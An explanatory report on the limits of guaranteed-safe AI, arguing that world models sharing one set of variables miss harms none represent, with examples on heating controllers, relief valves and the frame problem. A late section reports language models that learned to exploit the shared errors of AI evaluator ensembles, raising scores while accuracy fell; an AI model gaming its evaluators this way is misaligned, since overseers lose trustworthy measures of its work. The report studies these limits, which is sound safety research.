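# Shared ontology as a common blind spot in sets of world models

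## What does it mean for a set of world models to share an ontology?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical assurance about their effects on the world, much as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices come with safety certificates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and grouped several existing research programmes under it. The paper argues that testing can show that a system misbehaves but not that it never will. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. The paper therefore calls for a proof of safety, or at least an upper bound on the probability of harm.

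### World model, specification and verifier

Such a proof needs three components. The world model is a mathematical description that predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and designers write it in the world model's variables. The verifier is a procedure that checks the AI system against the specification and returns a proof, a probability bound or some comparable assurance. One of the paper's examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and the verifier checks whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit.

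In the formal version, given in an appendix to the paper, the specification takes a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if it falls in a permitted range. Because the real world is not an input, the guarantee holds only relative to the model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They also show in a simple case how uncertainty about the model affects the guarantee. If engineers have reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and *n* = 100, that is about 90 per cent. But someone still has to supply ε, and it is hard to see how they could estimate it for an error that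 nobody has thought of.

They respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right for a friction coefficient or a failure rate, which an auditor can find in the model and dispute. It is less convincing for a variable that nobody included, because the auditor has nothing in the model to dispute.

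The best-funded attempt to build the machinery is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous system act only after a checker had verified a proof about its effects. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), Ammann reports that ARIA has since moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for formal modelling and proof, and that the first applications will be in cybersecurity. She also observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully. Those assumptions include the choice of variables.

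### Many models and one worst case

Designers seldom have grounds for trusting a single world model. Past data usually fit several models, and many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data. Human behaviour is even harder to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and legibly. Their definition therefore allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single model. The hypothesis set is the collection of candidate models against which a plan must pass.

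A designer can be unsure which candidate model is right in two ways. Under Bayesian uncertainty, the designer gives each model a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and judges a plan by its average result, weighted by those probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the designer assigns no single probability to each model, and often uses a set of probability distributions instead. Without a single set of weights, the designer can't calculate a single average, so the designer usually plans for the worst case, choosing the plan whose worst result across the models is best, or at least acceptable.

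Suppose a water company must choose between two plans for the summer, pumping from the river or from some old wells. Its specification requires the probability of a shortage to be at most 5 per cent. It has three world models, which differ in how much rain falls, and the invented figures below give the probability of a shortage in each.

| World model | River plan | Well plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wet summer | 0.1% | 2% |
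| Average summer | 1% | 2.5% |
| Drought | 20% | 3% |
| **Worst case** | **20%** | **3%** |

A Bayesian planner who gives the three summers probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 per cent calculates an average risk of about 1.4 per cent for the river and 2.2 per cent for the wells, and so chooses the river. A worst-case planner rejects the river because of the drought row and chooses the wells, which stay under the limit in every row. The founding ARIA thesis proposes a worst-case guarantee. For every condition in a possibly infinite family of plausible starting conditions, the probability of an unsafe course of events must stay below a stated percentage. Dalrymple also wants a modelling language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, so that a model can assign probabilities to rainfall but not to what the neighbours will do.

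*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) presents a mixed method and calls its world models theories. The method multiplies each theory's current probability given the data by the probability of harm that the theory predicts for the proposed action. It then divides the largest of these products by δ times the prior probability of the true theory, where δ is the accepted risk of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real probability of harm never exceeds the result. The bound is cautious. If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the division multiplies every product by 200, so a theory with a current probability of one in a thousand that predicts harm half the time is enough to raise the bound to at least 10 per cent. The proof relies on the true theory's product being among those compared, since the largest product then cannot be smaller than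 it. This step fails if the true theory is not in the set. The method also requires every theory to assign a probability to the same event, "harm".

### The parts of an ontology

The ontology of a world model consists of the state variables it contains, the way it divides the world into causes and effects, and the abstraction that maps real situations to its states. Any one of these parts can be wrong while the other two are right. This use of the word is narrower than in philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists.

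- **Variables.** A host plans a dinner from a list of guests, their favourite dishes and the time they will arrive. The list has no column for allergies.
- **Causal division.** A driver finds that the headlights are dim and the battery keeps going flat, and treats these as separate faults. He buys new bulbs and a new battery. A failing alternator was behind both, so he has recorded every symptom correctly and divided the causes wrongly.
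- **Abstraction.** A shopping app records "milk: yes" whether the carton is a day old or three weeks old. It has a variable for milk, but fresh and sour milk map to the same value.

Every usable world model omits nearly everything, and an omission matters only if it bears on safety. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system will operate. A coarser set of states can make verification tractable but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

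A set of world models shares an ontology when all its members have the same variables, the same causal division and the same abstraction. The three summers in the table share one because each contains rainfall, demand, river flow, well level and supply, and they differ only in the numbers. The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly fixes a set of states first, then defines the set of all world models as functions on those states. Two models can therefore differ on everything that happens to a state, but not on what the states are. A set can have a blind spot even without a fully shared ontology, because an omitted variable is a feature of the real world that no model in the set represents, and models with quite different variables can all omit the same one.

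Designers of such systems have considered ontology. In his thesis, Dalrymple describes an ontology as a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships. Rather than fix one, he sets out to build a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can write many ontologies. One of his examples is ordinary differential equations, which require a model to consist of quantities and rates of change but leave open which quantities. He hopes that experts working with AI assistants will use the framework to describe all the causal routes by which an AI deployment might do harm. But the framework does not ensure that people will include every variable it allows them to write down, and a verifier works only on the models they have actually written.

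### How an omission does damage

The well plan passed, but heavy pumping may make the ground sink, and sinking ground cracks the mains. If none of the models represents ground movement, it is a *hidden cause*, an omitted variable that influences variables the models do represent. Here it affects supply, so the models' supply forecasts are wrong. The true risk of a shortage might be 15 per cent, when the figure in the worst row of the table is 3 per cent.

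Or the wells may contain arsenic. The risk of a shortage really is 3 per cent, so the guarantee is true, but the plan still makes people ill. This is a *hidden harm*, a bad outcome that the specification cannot mention because it is the value of an omitted variable. The 2024 definition requires a world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", but arsenic is irrelevant to a specification about shortages, so a model that omits it meets that requirement as written.

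A broader specification does not automatically help either. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example that requires the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to be below one in ten thousand. The formula applies a predicate, "Harmed", to people in the world model, and this predicate must also be defined on the model's states. A person whom the model does not contain cannot count as harmed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that the same problem affects methods that protect people by preserving their options, because computing whether an action is reversible, or how much power it leaves people, requires a model that already contains the relevant stakeholders, options and consequences.

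The remaining kind of damage comes from *merged states*, which are real situations that differ in safety but count as one state in every model. Suppose two wells have the same water level, but one has a sound casing and the other has a casing that will collapse under heavy pumping. If the models record only the level, any rule written in their variables must treat the wells alike, so a rule that allows heavy pumping at that level would be safe for one well and ruin the other. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in models learned from experience. Two histories can be interchangeable for predicting reward but differ in a variable the system needs to choose the safe action, so a model that suffices for the task may not suffice for safety. These categories overlap (the weak casing is also a hidden cause), but distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one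 may not fix another. For example, better forecasts of supply would not reveal the arsenic.

### Parameters, dynamics, variables

Engineers who verify hardware and software encountered this problem before anyone discussed guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) note that the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined interface between the system and its environment. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that a model of the environment should contain.

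Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, sorted uncertainty about an environment into three kinds. Engineers face uncertainty about *parameters* when they know the variables and the form of the laws that govern them but lack some of the numbers. They face uncertainty about *dynamics* when they know the variables but not the laws, and uncertainty about *variables* when they do not fully know which things are in the environment or which quantities describe them. Seshia notes that various techniques exist for estimating parameters and that the other two kinds are much harder.

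Seshia's example is a self-driving car that travels at 20 metres a second past a slow lane of five other cars. The natural safety property is that its distance from every object stays above zero, but nobody has a full list of the objects at design time. Seshia therefore substitutes a weaker property, which covers only the objects that the car's sensors detect and only the next two seconds, the time the car needs to stop. He states that the substitution is sound only if the weaker property implies the original one over those two seconds. It does in this example because he assumes that the car's laser scanner covers the whole scene.

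A hypothesis set for this road could vary a parameter, with a model for every braking distance from 24 to 48 metres, the range Seshia gives for different road surfaces. It could also vary the dynamics, with a model for every way the five drivers might change lanes. The set would then be infinite, but every model in it would have five other cars, and none would include a cyclist whom the scanner fails to register. The water company's set is narrower, since it varies only the rainfall. Even if it included rival accounts of how the river refills, it would still leave out arsenic. Sets of world models usually look like this, because numbers and laws are what designers know how to vary once they have settled the list of variables. Some of the methods that Dalrymple and colleagues survey could in principle be exceptions, because they learn a distribution over whole programs or causal models, and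 two programs can contain different variables.

The same line separates known unknowns from unknown unknowns. In an example from *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), engineers know only that a car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass is a known unknown because their model has a variable for it, and they can narrow the range by collecting data. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) equates unknown unknowns with *ontological uncertainty*, which it defines as complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. Weighing the car more carefully would not reveal a variable missing from the model. As a rule of thumb, the paper says that known unknowns affect how accurate a model is, while unknown unknowns affect whether it is correct at all, though it acknowledges that the border between them is blurred.

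Under that definition, a model can omit a possibility that its builder knows about. Suppose two hydrologists build identical models that leave out arsenic. One knows about arsenic but omits it because another department tests for it. The other has never heard of arsenic in well water. Only the second is in a state of *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure whether it holds. The verifier will return the same result for both models, but an auditor who asks what the model leaves out will learn about the arsenic only from the first hydrologist.

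## Why does planning for the worst model miss what no model represents?

A worst-case planner judges a plan only by what the models predict for it. If every model makes the same predictions for two plans, the planner has no reason to prefer either, even if one of them would kill someone. The derivation below is original to this report. It relies mostly on definitions from Dalrymple and colleagues and uses their letters X and A for real and abstract states.

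### The argument in symbols

Let X be the set of real states, where a real state includes everything about a situation, and let A be the set of states that the models share. The models' abstraction p maps each real state x to its description p(x) in their variables. For a simple thermostat, x is the full state of the house and p(x) might be "19°C".

Carrying out a plan π in the real world produces a path through X, meaning a sequence of real states. A world model m has no access to that path. Given π, it predicts a path through A, or a probability distribution over such paths, and m(π) stands for this prediction. The safety specification φ then scores the prediction from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable). Over a hypothesis set M, the worst-case score of the plan is

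W(π) = the smallest value of φ(m(π)) over all models m in M.

If two plans, π₁ and π₂, have m(π₁) = m(π₂) in every model, then W is computed from the same numbers for both, so their scores are equal. The formula doesn't include the real paths through X, so the plans can differ without limit in anything that p discards.

Suppose the heating controller in a small flat can run either a 2-kilowatt electric heater or a gas heater without a flue that gives off the same heat. If the models contain only temperature and energy use, both plans score the same in every model, even though the gas heater fills the flat with exhaust fumes. Worst-case planning therefore has no basis for choosing the electric heater, and neither does Bayesian averaging or any other rule that uses only those scores. People are more likely to overlook the problem in worst-case planning because the method has a reputation for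 caution.

Adding more models over A does not reliably solve this problem. A new model can separate the two plans only if it predicts different values for some variable already in A. If the plans really differ only in fumes, a model that separates them must be wrong about the temperature or the energy use, and it would rule out the gas heater only by luck. The designer also cannot add every conceivable model over A, because for any plan, including doing nothing, some model would predict a forbidden state, and so every plan would fail. The designer therefore has to choose which models to include, and does so by judging which claims about temperature and energy are plausible.

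It is also possible to state what would make the guarantee carry over to the real world. Let H be the set of real paths that are in fact harmful, and B the set of paths through A that the specification forbids. Two conditions are enough:

1. Every path in H maps to a path in B, so the specification forbids everything harmful.
2. For every plan, at least one model in M gives B a probability no lower than the real one.

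The real probability of harm is then at most the real probability of B, which is at most the highest probability of B in any model. A hidden harm breaks the first condition, and a hidden cause breaks the second. A sound over-approximation, which allows every behaviour the real system can show, can secure the second condition but does not affect the first.

### A hidden harm: the heating controller

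In this example, with invented figures, a controller manages an old house with a gas fire that draws its air from the room. The controller's three models include temperature and energy use but differ in how well the house holds heat. The specification allows at most a 1 per cent probability that the temperature leaves the range from 18 to 23°C. Among the plans that meet this requirement, the controller chooses the one with the lowest worst-case energy use.

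| Model of the house | Vents open | Vents closed |
|---|---|---|
| Well insulated | 0.2% risk, 40 kWh a day | 0.1% risk, 30 kWh a day |
| Average | 0.4% risk, 46 kWh a day | 0.2% risk, 34 kWh a day |
| Draughty | 0.8% risk, 55 kWh a day | 0.3% risk, 41 kWh a day |
| **Worst case** | **0.8% risk, 55 kWh a day** | **0.3% risk, 41 kWh a day** |
| Real carbon monoxide level (in no model) | 5 parts per million | 800 parts per million |

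Both plans pass, and the controller closes the vents because that saves 14 kWh a day in the worst case. Carbon monoxide then rises to a level that can kill within hours.

The forecasts in the table may all be correct, in which case an engineer who checked them against the thermometer and the gas meter would find nothing to fix. The plan would pass even under a perfect model of temperature and energy. *Towards Safe World Models* notes more generally that a planner may report no violations in its model and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

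A fourth model, for an unusually cold winter, would raise the energy figures in both columns. But closed vents keep warm air in, so closing them will score better under any physically sensible model of temperature and energy. Adding a hundred such models would only make the designer more confident in the lethal plan.

### A hidden cause: two relief valves

A factory's pressure tank has two relief valves and is unprotected only when both fail. Each valve fails on 1 per cent of days. Nobody has noticed that the failures happen only on very cold days, which make up 2 per cent of days. On those days, each valve fails with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Both therefore fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent of days, or about one day in 200.

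The designers' models contain the pressure and the condition of each valve, but not the weather. They treat the valves' failures as independent and, to be careful, let each valve's failure rate range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, which includes the true rate of 1 per cent. In the worst model, both valves fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of days, or one day in 2,500. In reality, both fail 12.5 times as often as that model predicts.

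The designers would have to raise the failure rates to about 7 per cent, seven times what either valve shows in practice, to reach the true figure by adjusting those rates alone. A set of models that left open how the two valves' failures are related could cover the cold days without including cold as a variable, but the resulting plan would be somewhat more cautious.

An identity in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains the size of the error. The probability that two components fail together equals the product of their separate failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the failures tend to coincide. For the valves, the product is 0.01 per cent and the covariance is 0.49 per cent. An engineer who knew each rate exactly and multiplied them would miss 98 per cent of the risk of joint failure.

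Software engineers met a similar problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same one. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others. That variation alone makes the versions' failures dependent, and the more the difficulty varies, the more dependent they become. A very cold day is like a hard input that both valves receive at once. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of such models by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that the assumption of independence is untenable and that the degree of dependence in a given system is hard to assess.

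Two safety devices can share many things besides the weather. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, lists sensors, power supplies, networks, software, mechanical supports and maintenance procedures, and shows that even a rare common cause can dominate the result. Suppose two barriers each fail 1 per cent of the time on their own, and a shared fault disables both 0.1 per cent of the time. They then fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, eleven times the rate for independent barriers.

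Dalrymple and colleagues use independent failures to show how engineers can get a quantitative bound. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². They suggest that this could apply to the different sensors on a self-driving car, or to an ensemble of models that screens for malicious inputs. They state the independence condition explicitly, but an engineer can check it only by thinking of what the components might have in common or by collecting data on joint failures.

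Safety engineers address the first of these with common cause analysis, which safety standards often require. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool in which the engineer names a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and lists the faults it can trigger together. The tool treats all other faults as independent. Until somebody thought to include cold weather, the tool would multiply the two failure rates, just as the factory's designers did.

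Data might not reveal the problem either. Suppose an inspector tests the first valve on some randomly chosen days and the second valve on others. Each valve fails about 1 per cent of its tests, as the models predict. These results are equally compatible with valves that never fail on the same day and valves that always do, because the inspector never tests both on the same day.

More testing of this kind makes the guarantee worse. If it narrows the estimate of each valve's failure rate to between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, the worst-case figure for both valves failing drops from 0.04 to about 0.012 per cent, and the true rate is about 41 times that new figure.

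Testing both valves on the same days would help. Over 1,000 days the inspector would expect five joint failures, compared with 0.1 if the valves were independent, and could infer that something links them without knowing what it is. But according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers typically have a very large set of data on the failures of single components and a much smaller one on joint failures.

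### Merged states: the warehouse robot

The map p itself merges states. Suppose the models for a warehouse robot describe each box by its size and weight. One box in 100 holds bottles of acid, and fast handling breaks the bottles in half of those boxes, so past records show spills from 0.5 per cent of boxes. The models' risk estimates range from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent and the specification allows 1 per cent, so fast handling passes.

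Then a lorry arrives carrying only boxes of acid. The real risk is now 50 per cent for each box. But p maps a box of acid to the same state as a box of books of the same size and weight, so every model gives the same figure as it did the day before.

A camera that can read hazard labels would not help if p discards the reading. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the equivalent failure in learned models, where the data contain the warning sign but the model loses it when compressing the data into an internal state. A robot rewarded for moving boxes quickly does not need the label until a bottle breaks.

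### Why agreement is weak evidence

Designers may be reassured when many models, perhaps from different teams, all predict that the same plan is safe. Whether this agreement should reassure them depends on what the models would have predicted if the plan had been dangerous.

The most careful debate on this question is about climate models, because they often agree and also share many simplifications. Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among present-day models does not by itself show that an interesting prediction is likely to be true. Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among varied models is valuable evidence more generally. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) lists Cartwright, Woodward, and Orzack and Sober among the doubters, and Weisberg, Schupbach, Staley and Dethier among the defenders.

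Dethier's defence in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* is particularly relevant because he accepts that the models share omissions. He starts from the standard rule that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more likely when the first is true. With several models, one multiplies their separate likelihood ratios, then corrects for how well each hypothesis explains why the results cluster.

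In Dethier's example, ten models agree on a hypothesis, such as that doubling carbon dioxide causes warming within a certain range. Each model is only 1.5 times as likely to give that result if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Dethier also assumes, pessimistically, that the hypothesis being false would explain the clustering five times as well as its being true. The combined ratio is still 1.5¹⁰ ÷ 5, or about 12, enough to raise confidence in the hypothesis from 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent. He argues that omissions make models less precise but seldom make them worse than a coin toss.

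This is a good reason to give some weight to agreement among imperfect models that are each at least slightly sensitive to the truth, as in Dethier's example. The heating models are not sensitive to carbon monoxide at all. They would forecast the same temperatures and energy use whether the air contained 5 or 800 parts per million of it. Each likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the correction for clustering is also 1, and the product is 1 however many models there are. Their agreement should not change anyone's opinion about whether the air is safe to breathe.

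Dethier also relies on validation. He argues that if climate models were much more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths, comparisons with data should have revealed it. That is plausible for an omitted process that affects the temperatures scientists measure. But these comparisons would not reveal an omitted gas, because the thermometer readings would match the forecasts.

So agreement among the models can give some protection against a hidden cause that leaves a trace in the data behind them, but none against a hidden harm that leaves no trace there. In the valve example, the hidden cause left a trace in the dates of the failures, but the inspector's tests could not detect it because they were done on separate days.

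*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reaches a closely related result for groups of AI judges that score a language model's answers. It models each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, part of which may be common to all the judges.

The judges' scores alone cannot identify the error that all the judges share. If the true quality of each answer were lower by some amount and every judge's error were higher by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreement between the judges. Telling the two situations apart requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption.

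A larger panel does not average the common error away either. If the common error and each judge's individual error both have a variance of 1, the error in the average score has a variance of 1.1 with ten judges and 1.001 with a thousand. Taking the lowest score, as a worst-case planner would, guards against one generous judge but not against an error that raises every score equally, because the lowest score rises by the same amount.

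In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained groups of reward models, which estimate how much people would like an answer, and used them to guide a language model. Using groups reduced how much the language model exploited the reward models' errors but did not eliminate the problem, because all the members made similar errors. Groups generalised better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

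In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several AI evaluators at first became better at school mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. These evaluators are not world models, and their shared errors need not come from a missing variable. But the experiments show that a group of evaluators can give bad work increasingly high scores when they share a weakness and a model is trained to raise those scores.

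### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the following assumptions, and a designer who can show that one of them fails has an answer to it.

- No model in the set represents the omitted variable. If the models contain different variables, A can stand for all of those variables together, and the argument applies to whatever is still missing.
- The specification scores only what the models predict. The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues is more permissive, since it lets a specification depend on the policy itself. Designers could simply forbid the controller to close the vents, and the ban would work whatever the models left out. Similarly, a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain listed pathogens concerns the machine's output and needs no forecast of what happens afterwards. But somebody has to have a reason for each ban, and the obvious reason for this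 one is carbon monoxide.
- The plans really do differ in the omitted variable, and the difference matters. The derivation shows that a worst-case check can miss such a difference, and leaves open how often it will.
- For a hidden cause, no model in the set reproduces the cause's effects by other means. A model that happened to give a 0.5 per cent chance of both valves failing would correct the worst case even if its builder had never thought about the weather.
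- Nothing outside the models steps in. A cheap carbon monoxide alarm that opens the vents would save the household, although the planner's calculation would be exactly as blind as before.

An exact tie also requires identical predictions for the two plans, as with the electric and gas heaters. A dangerous plan can win outright, as closing the vents did, if its predicted results are better in the variables that the models contain.

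The argument holds even if the hypothesis set is infinite, its models are accurate, the verifier has no bugs, and the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

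## What does the frame problem add to the argument?

A designer who responds to the argument so far by listing more variables, and what every action does to them, can prove very little from that list alone. Logicians working on AI found this in worlds of a few objects and a few actions, where they also had to assume that nothing else changes. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating that assumption, and the solutions to it show what a safety proof assumes.

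### Stating what stays the same

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove that a man who looked up a friend's number and dialled it would then be talking to him. The proof failed because their axioms allowed looking up a number to make the caller's telephone vanish or move the friend out of his house. They had to add explicit assumptions that neither happens.

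A *frame axiom* is a statement that an action leaves some fact unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan illustrates why such axioms are needed with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. Shanahan therefore adds two frame axioms, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting an object doesn't change its position.

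Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a model needs a frame axiom for almost every pair of an action and a fact. With 100 actions and 200 changeable facts, that is up to 20,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count 40,000 for a model of that size because they write one axiom for a fact that stays true and another for a fact that stays false.

Writing explicit frame axioms is tedious but cautious. If the designer forgets one, the verifier can't prove that the fact still holds after the action, and at worst it rejects a harmless plan. A forgotten effect is dangerous only if the designer has also written an axiom saying that it doesn't occur.

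### One axiom per fact

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, replaced the frame axioms with a single *successor-state axiom* for each fact. It gives every condition under which the fact holds after an action. Brachman and Levesque use the example of a robot among breakable objects. An object breaks if the robot drops it and it is fragile, or if a bomb goes off next to it, and it stops being broken if the robot repairs it. The successor-state axiom is then:

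Object x is broken after action a **if and only if**

- a is dropping x, and x is fragile; or
- a is exploding a bomb, and x is next to the bomb; or
- x was broken before a, and a is not repairing x.

Painting a vase isn't a drop, an explosion or a repair, so the axiom implies that the vase is broken afterwards if and only if it was broken before. In a model with 100 actions, this one axiom implies the same for all 97 actions it doesn't name. A set of 200 successor-state axioms replaces the 20,000 frame axioms, and another 100 axioms state when each action is possible.

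The saving comes from the words "only if". Brachman and Levesque introduce them as a completeness assumption that the listed conditions are all the conditions under which an action changes the fact. This is a *closure assumption*, an assumption that the listed causes, effects and preconditions are all there are. It is an extra claim about the world, which the designer can't derive from the list of effects. With successor-state axioms, facts therefore stay the same by default and change only through causes the designer listed, whereas hand-written frame axioms allowed any change the designer hadn't ruled out.

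In the earlier example of the old house with the gas fire, closing the vents filled the room with carbon monoxide. Suppose a careful engineer adds the missing fact and writes an axiom that the air is unsafe after an action if and only if the action is burning the dinner, or the air was unsafe before and the action is not opening a window. The axiom omits closing the vents, so the verifier can now prove that the air stays safe when the controller closes them.

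Unlike the original heating models, this one has the right variable, but it implies something false about that variable. The list therefore has to include a harm's causes as well as the harm itself. This error is easier to find, though, because an auditor can read the axiom and ask whether burnt dinners are really the only danger.

### Preconditions, side effects and missing facts

Closure assumptions also cover what an action requires. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible. The *qualification problem* is that a designer can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. A planner that had to check every precondition would never act, so at some point it has to assume that the rest hold.

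An action's effects can have further effects. If a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, the spoon moves too. The *ramification problem* is how to describe such indirect effects without listing each one under each action. The designer can instead write a general law, such as that whatever is in a cup moves with the cup.

But a law that relates facts does not specify which of them causes which. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both up. If only the second switch is up and someone flips the first, the law permits the lamp to come on, but it also permits the second switch to drop and the lamp to stay off. To rule out the second outcome, the designer has to add that the switches control the lamp, not the reverse. The carbon monoxide in the old house is a ramification too. Closing the vents harms nobody unless the fire is burning, so an engineer who lists the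 effects of vents and fires separately could easily miss the danger.

The *closed-world assumption* applies closure to present facts by treating whatever the database neither contains nor implies as false. Railway passengers rely on it when they conclude from a timetable that no train leaves at ten past three. That is sensible because the railway intends to list all its trains. It would be much less sensible to conclude that a well contains no arsenic because the water company's database doesn't mention any.

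Hayes came to think that the frame problem arose from one old-fashioned notation. Sandewall (1997), in *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, asked logicians to compare the assumptions built into their formalisms. The debate that followed took up Hayes's question of why the frame problem, if real, did not trouble people who built industrial planners or models of physical systems. Reiter replied that they avoid it by assuming complete information about the state of the world. He added that robots have to work without such information, or they would not need sensors.

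Reiter's reply is directly relevant to guaranteed-safe AI, where a world model may well be a simulation or a set of differential equations. A simulation needs no frame axioms, because each step updates some variables and leaves the rest unchanged. But it still has a closure assumption, which is that only the quantities listed as inputs to an update affect the result. For example, an equation that computes the next hour's room temperature from the present temperature, the heating and the weather outside assumes that nothing else makes a difference.

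### Solved for a fixed vocabulary

Shanahan judges the technical form of the frame problem "more-or-less solved". Early methods tried to keep the number of changes as small as possible. Their best-known failure was the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. These methods allowed the gun to unload itself during the wait, because a story in which the gun unloads and the victim survives has no more changes than one in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Reiter had proposed in 1980 that a fact persists whenever it is consistent to assume so. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz recounts that this rule remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and on solvers for logical constraints vindicated it and put it to practical use.

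For any list of facts and actions, engineers can now state briefly that an action changes nothing on the list beyond its stated effects. Philosophers were more interested in where the list comes from. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. After fetching a cup, the robot should revise its belief about the spoon but can leave its belief about the room temperature alone.

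Shanahan explains that relevance depends on the task, so the robot cannot consider only what is relevant without taking its task into account. Taking out the cup matters for making tea because the robot can now fill it, and for cleaning the cupboard because it exposes the shelf underneath. Hubert Dreyfus objected that rules for recognising the task would themselves have to pick out relevant features, which would require further rules, and so on without end. Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant, and compared the robot to Hamlet, who did not know when to stop thinking.

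Drew McDermott answered that people don't solve this problem either. They often overlook consequences, as novices do in chess, and still get by. That is a fair defence of a robot that makes tea, because an occasional spill does little harm. It doesn't transfer well to a guarantee that quantifies risk, because we can't calculate the risk from the fact that people usually manage.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophical objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem. He may well be right about the theory of mind, and Fodor's doubts about machines now look weaker in one respect, since a current language model asked about closing the vents would probably mention the gas fire. But the argument about guaranteed safety needs much less than Fodor claimed. Some person or machine has to choose a vocabulary before the verifier can start, and the technical solutions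 all begin after that choice.

Fodor also questioned the usual reason for assuming inertia, which is that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, because each one stops being a fridgeon. Shanahan concludes that assuming inertia is justified only with the right choice of objects and properties.

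Nobody will put fridgeons into a model of a house, but the example shows that an argument designers might well use is circular. An engineer may defend a short list of variables by saying that closing the vents changes hardly anything. That is true if one counts only temperatures and furniture, but not if one also counts the gases in the air, and the engineer chose what to count by writing the list.

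### What every model in the set assumes

These logicians were not writing about guaranteed-safe AI, but a verifier faces the same problem when it has to prove that something bad will *not* happen. The rule that a switch turns on a lamp doesn't rule out that the switch also blows up the boiler. A designer who wants a proof that even turning on the lamp is safe must therefore include a closure assumption, an assumption that nothing changes except what the model's rules specify.

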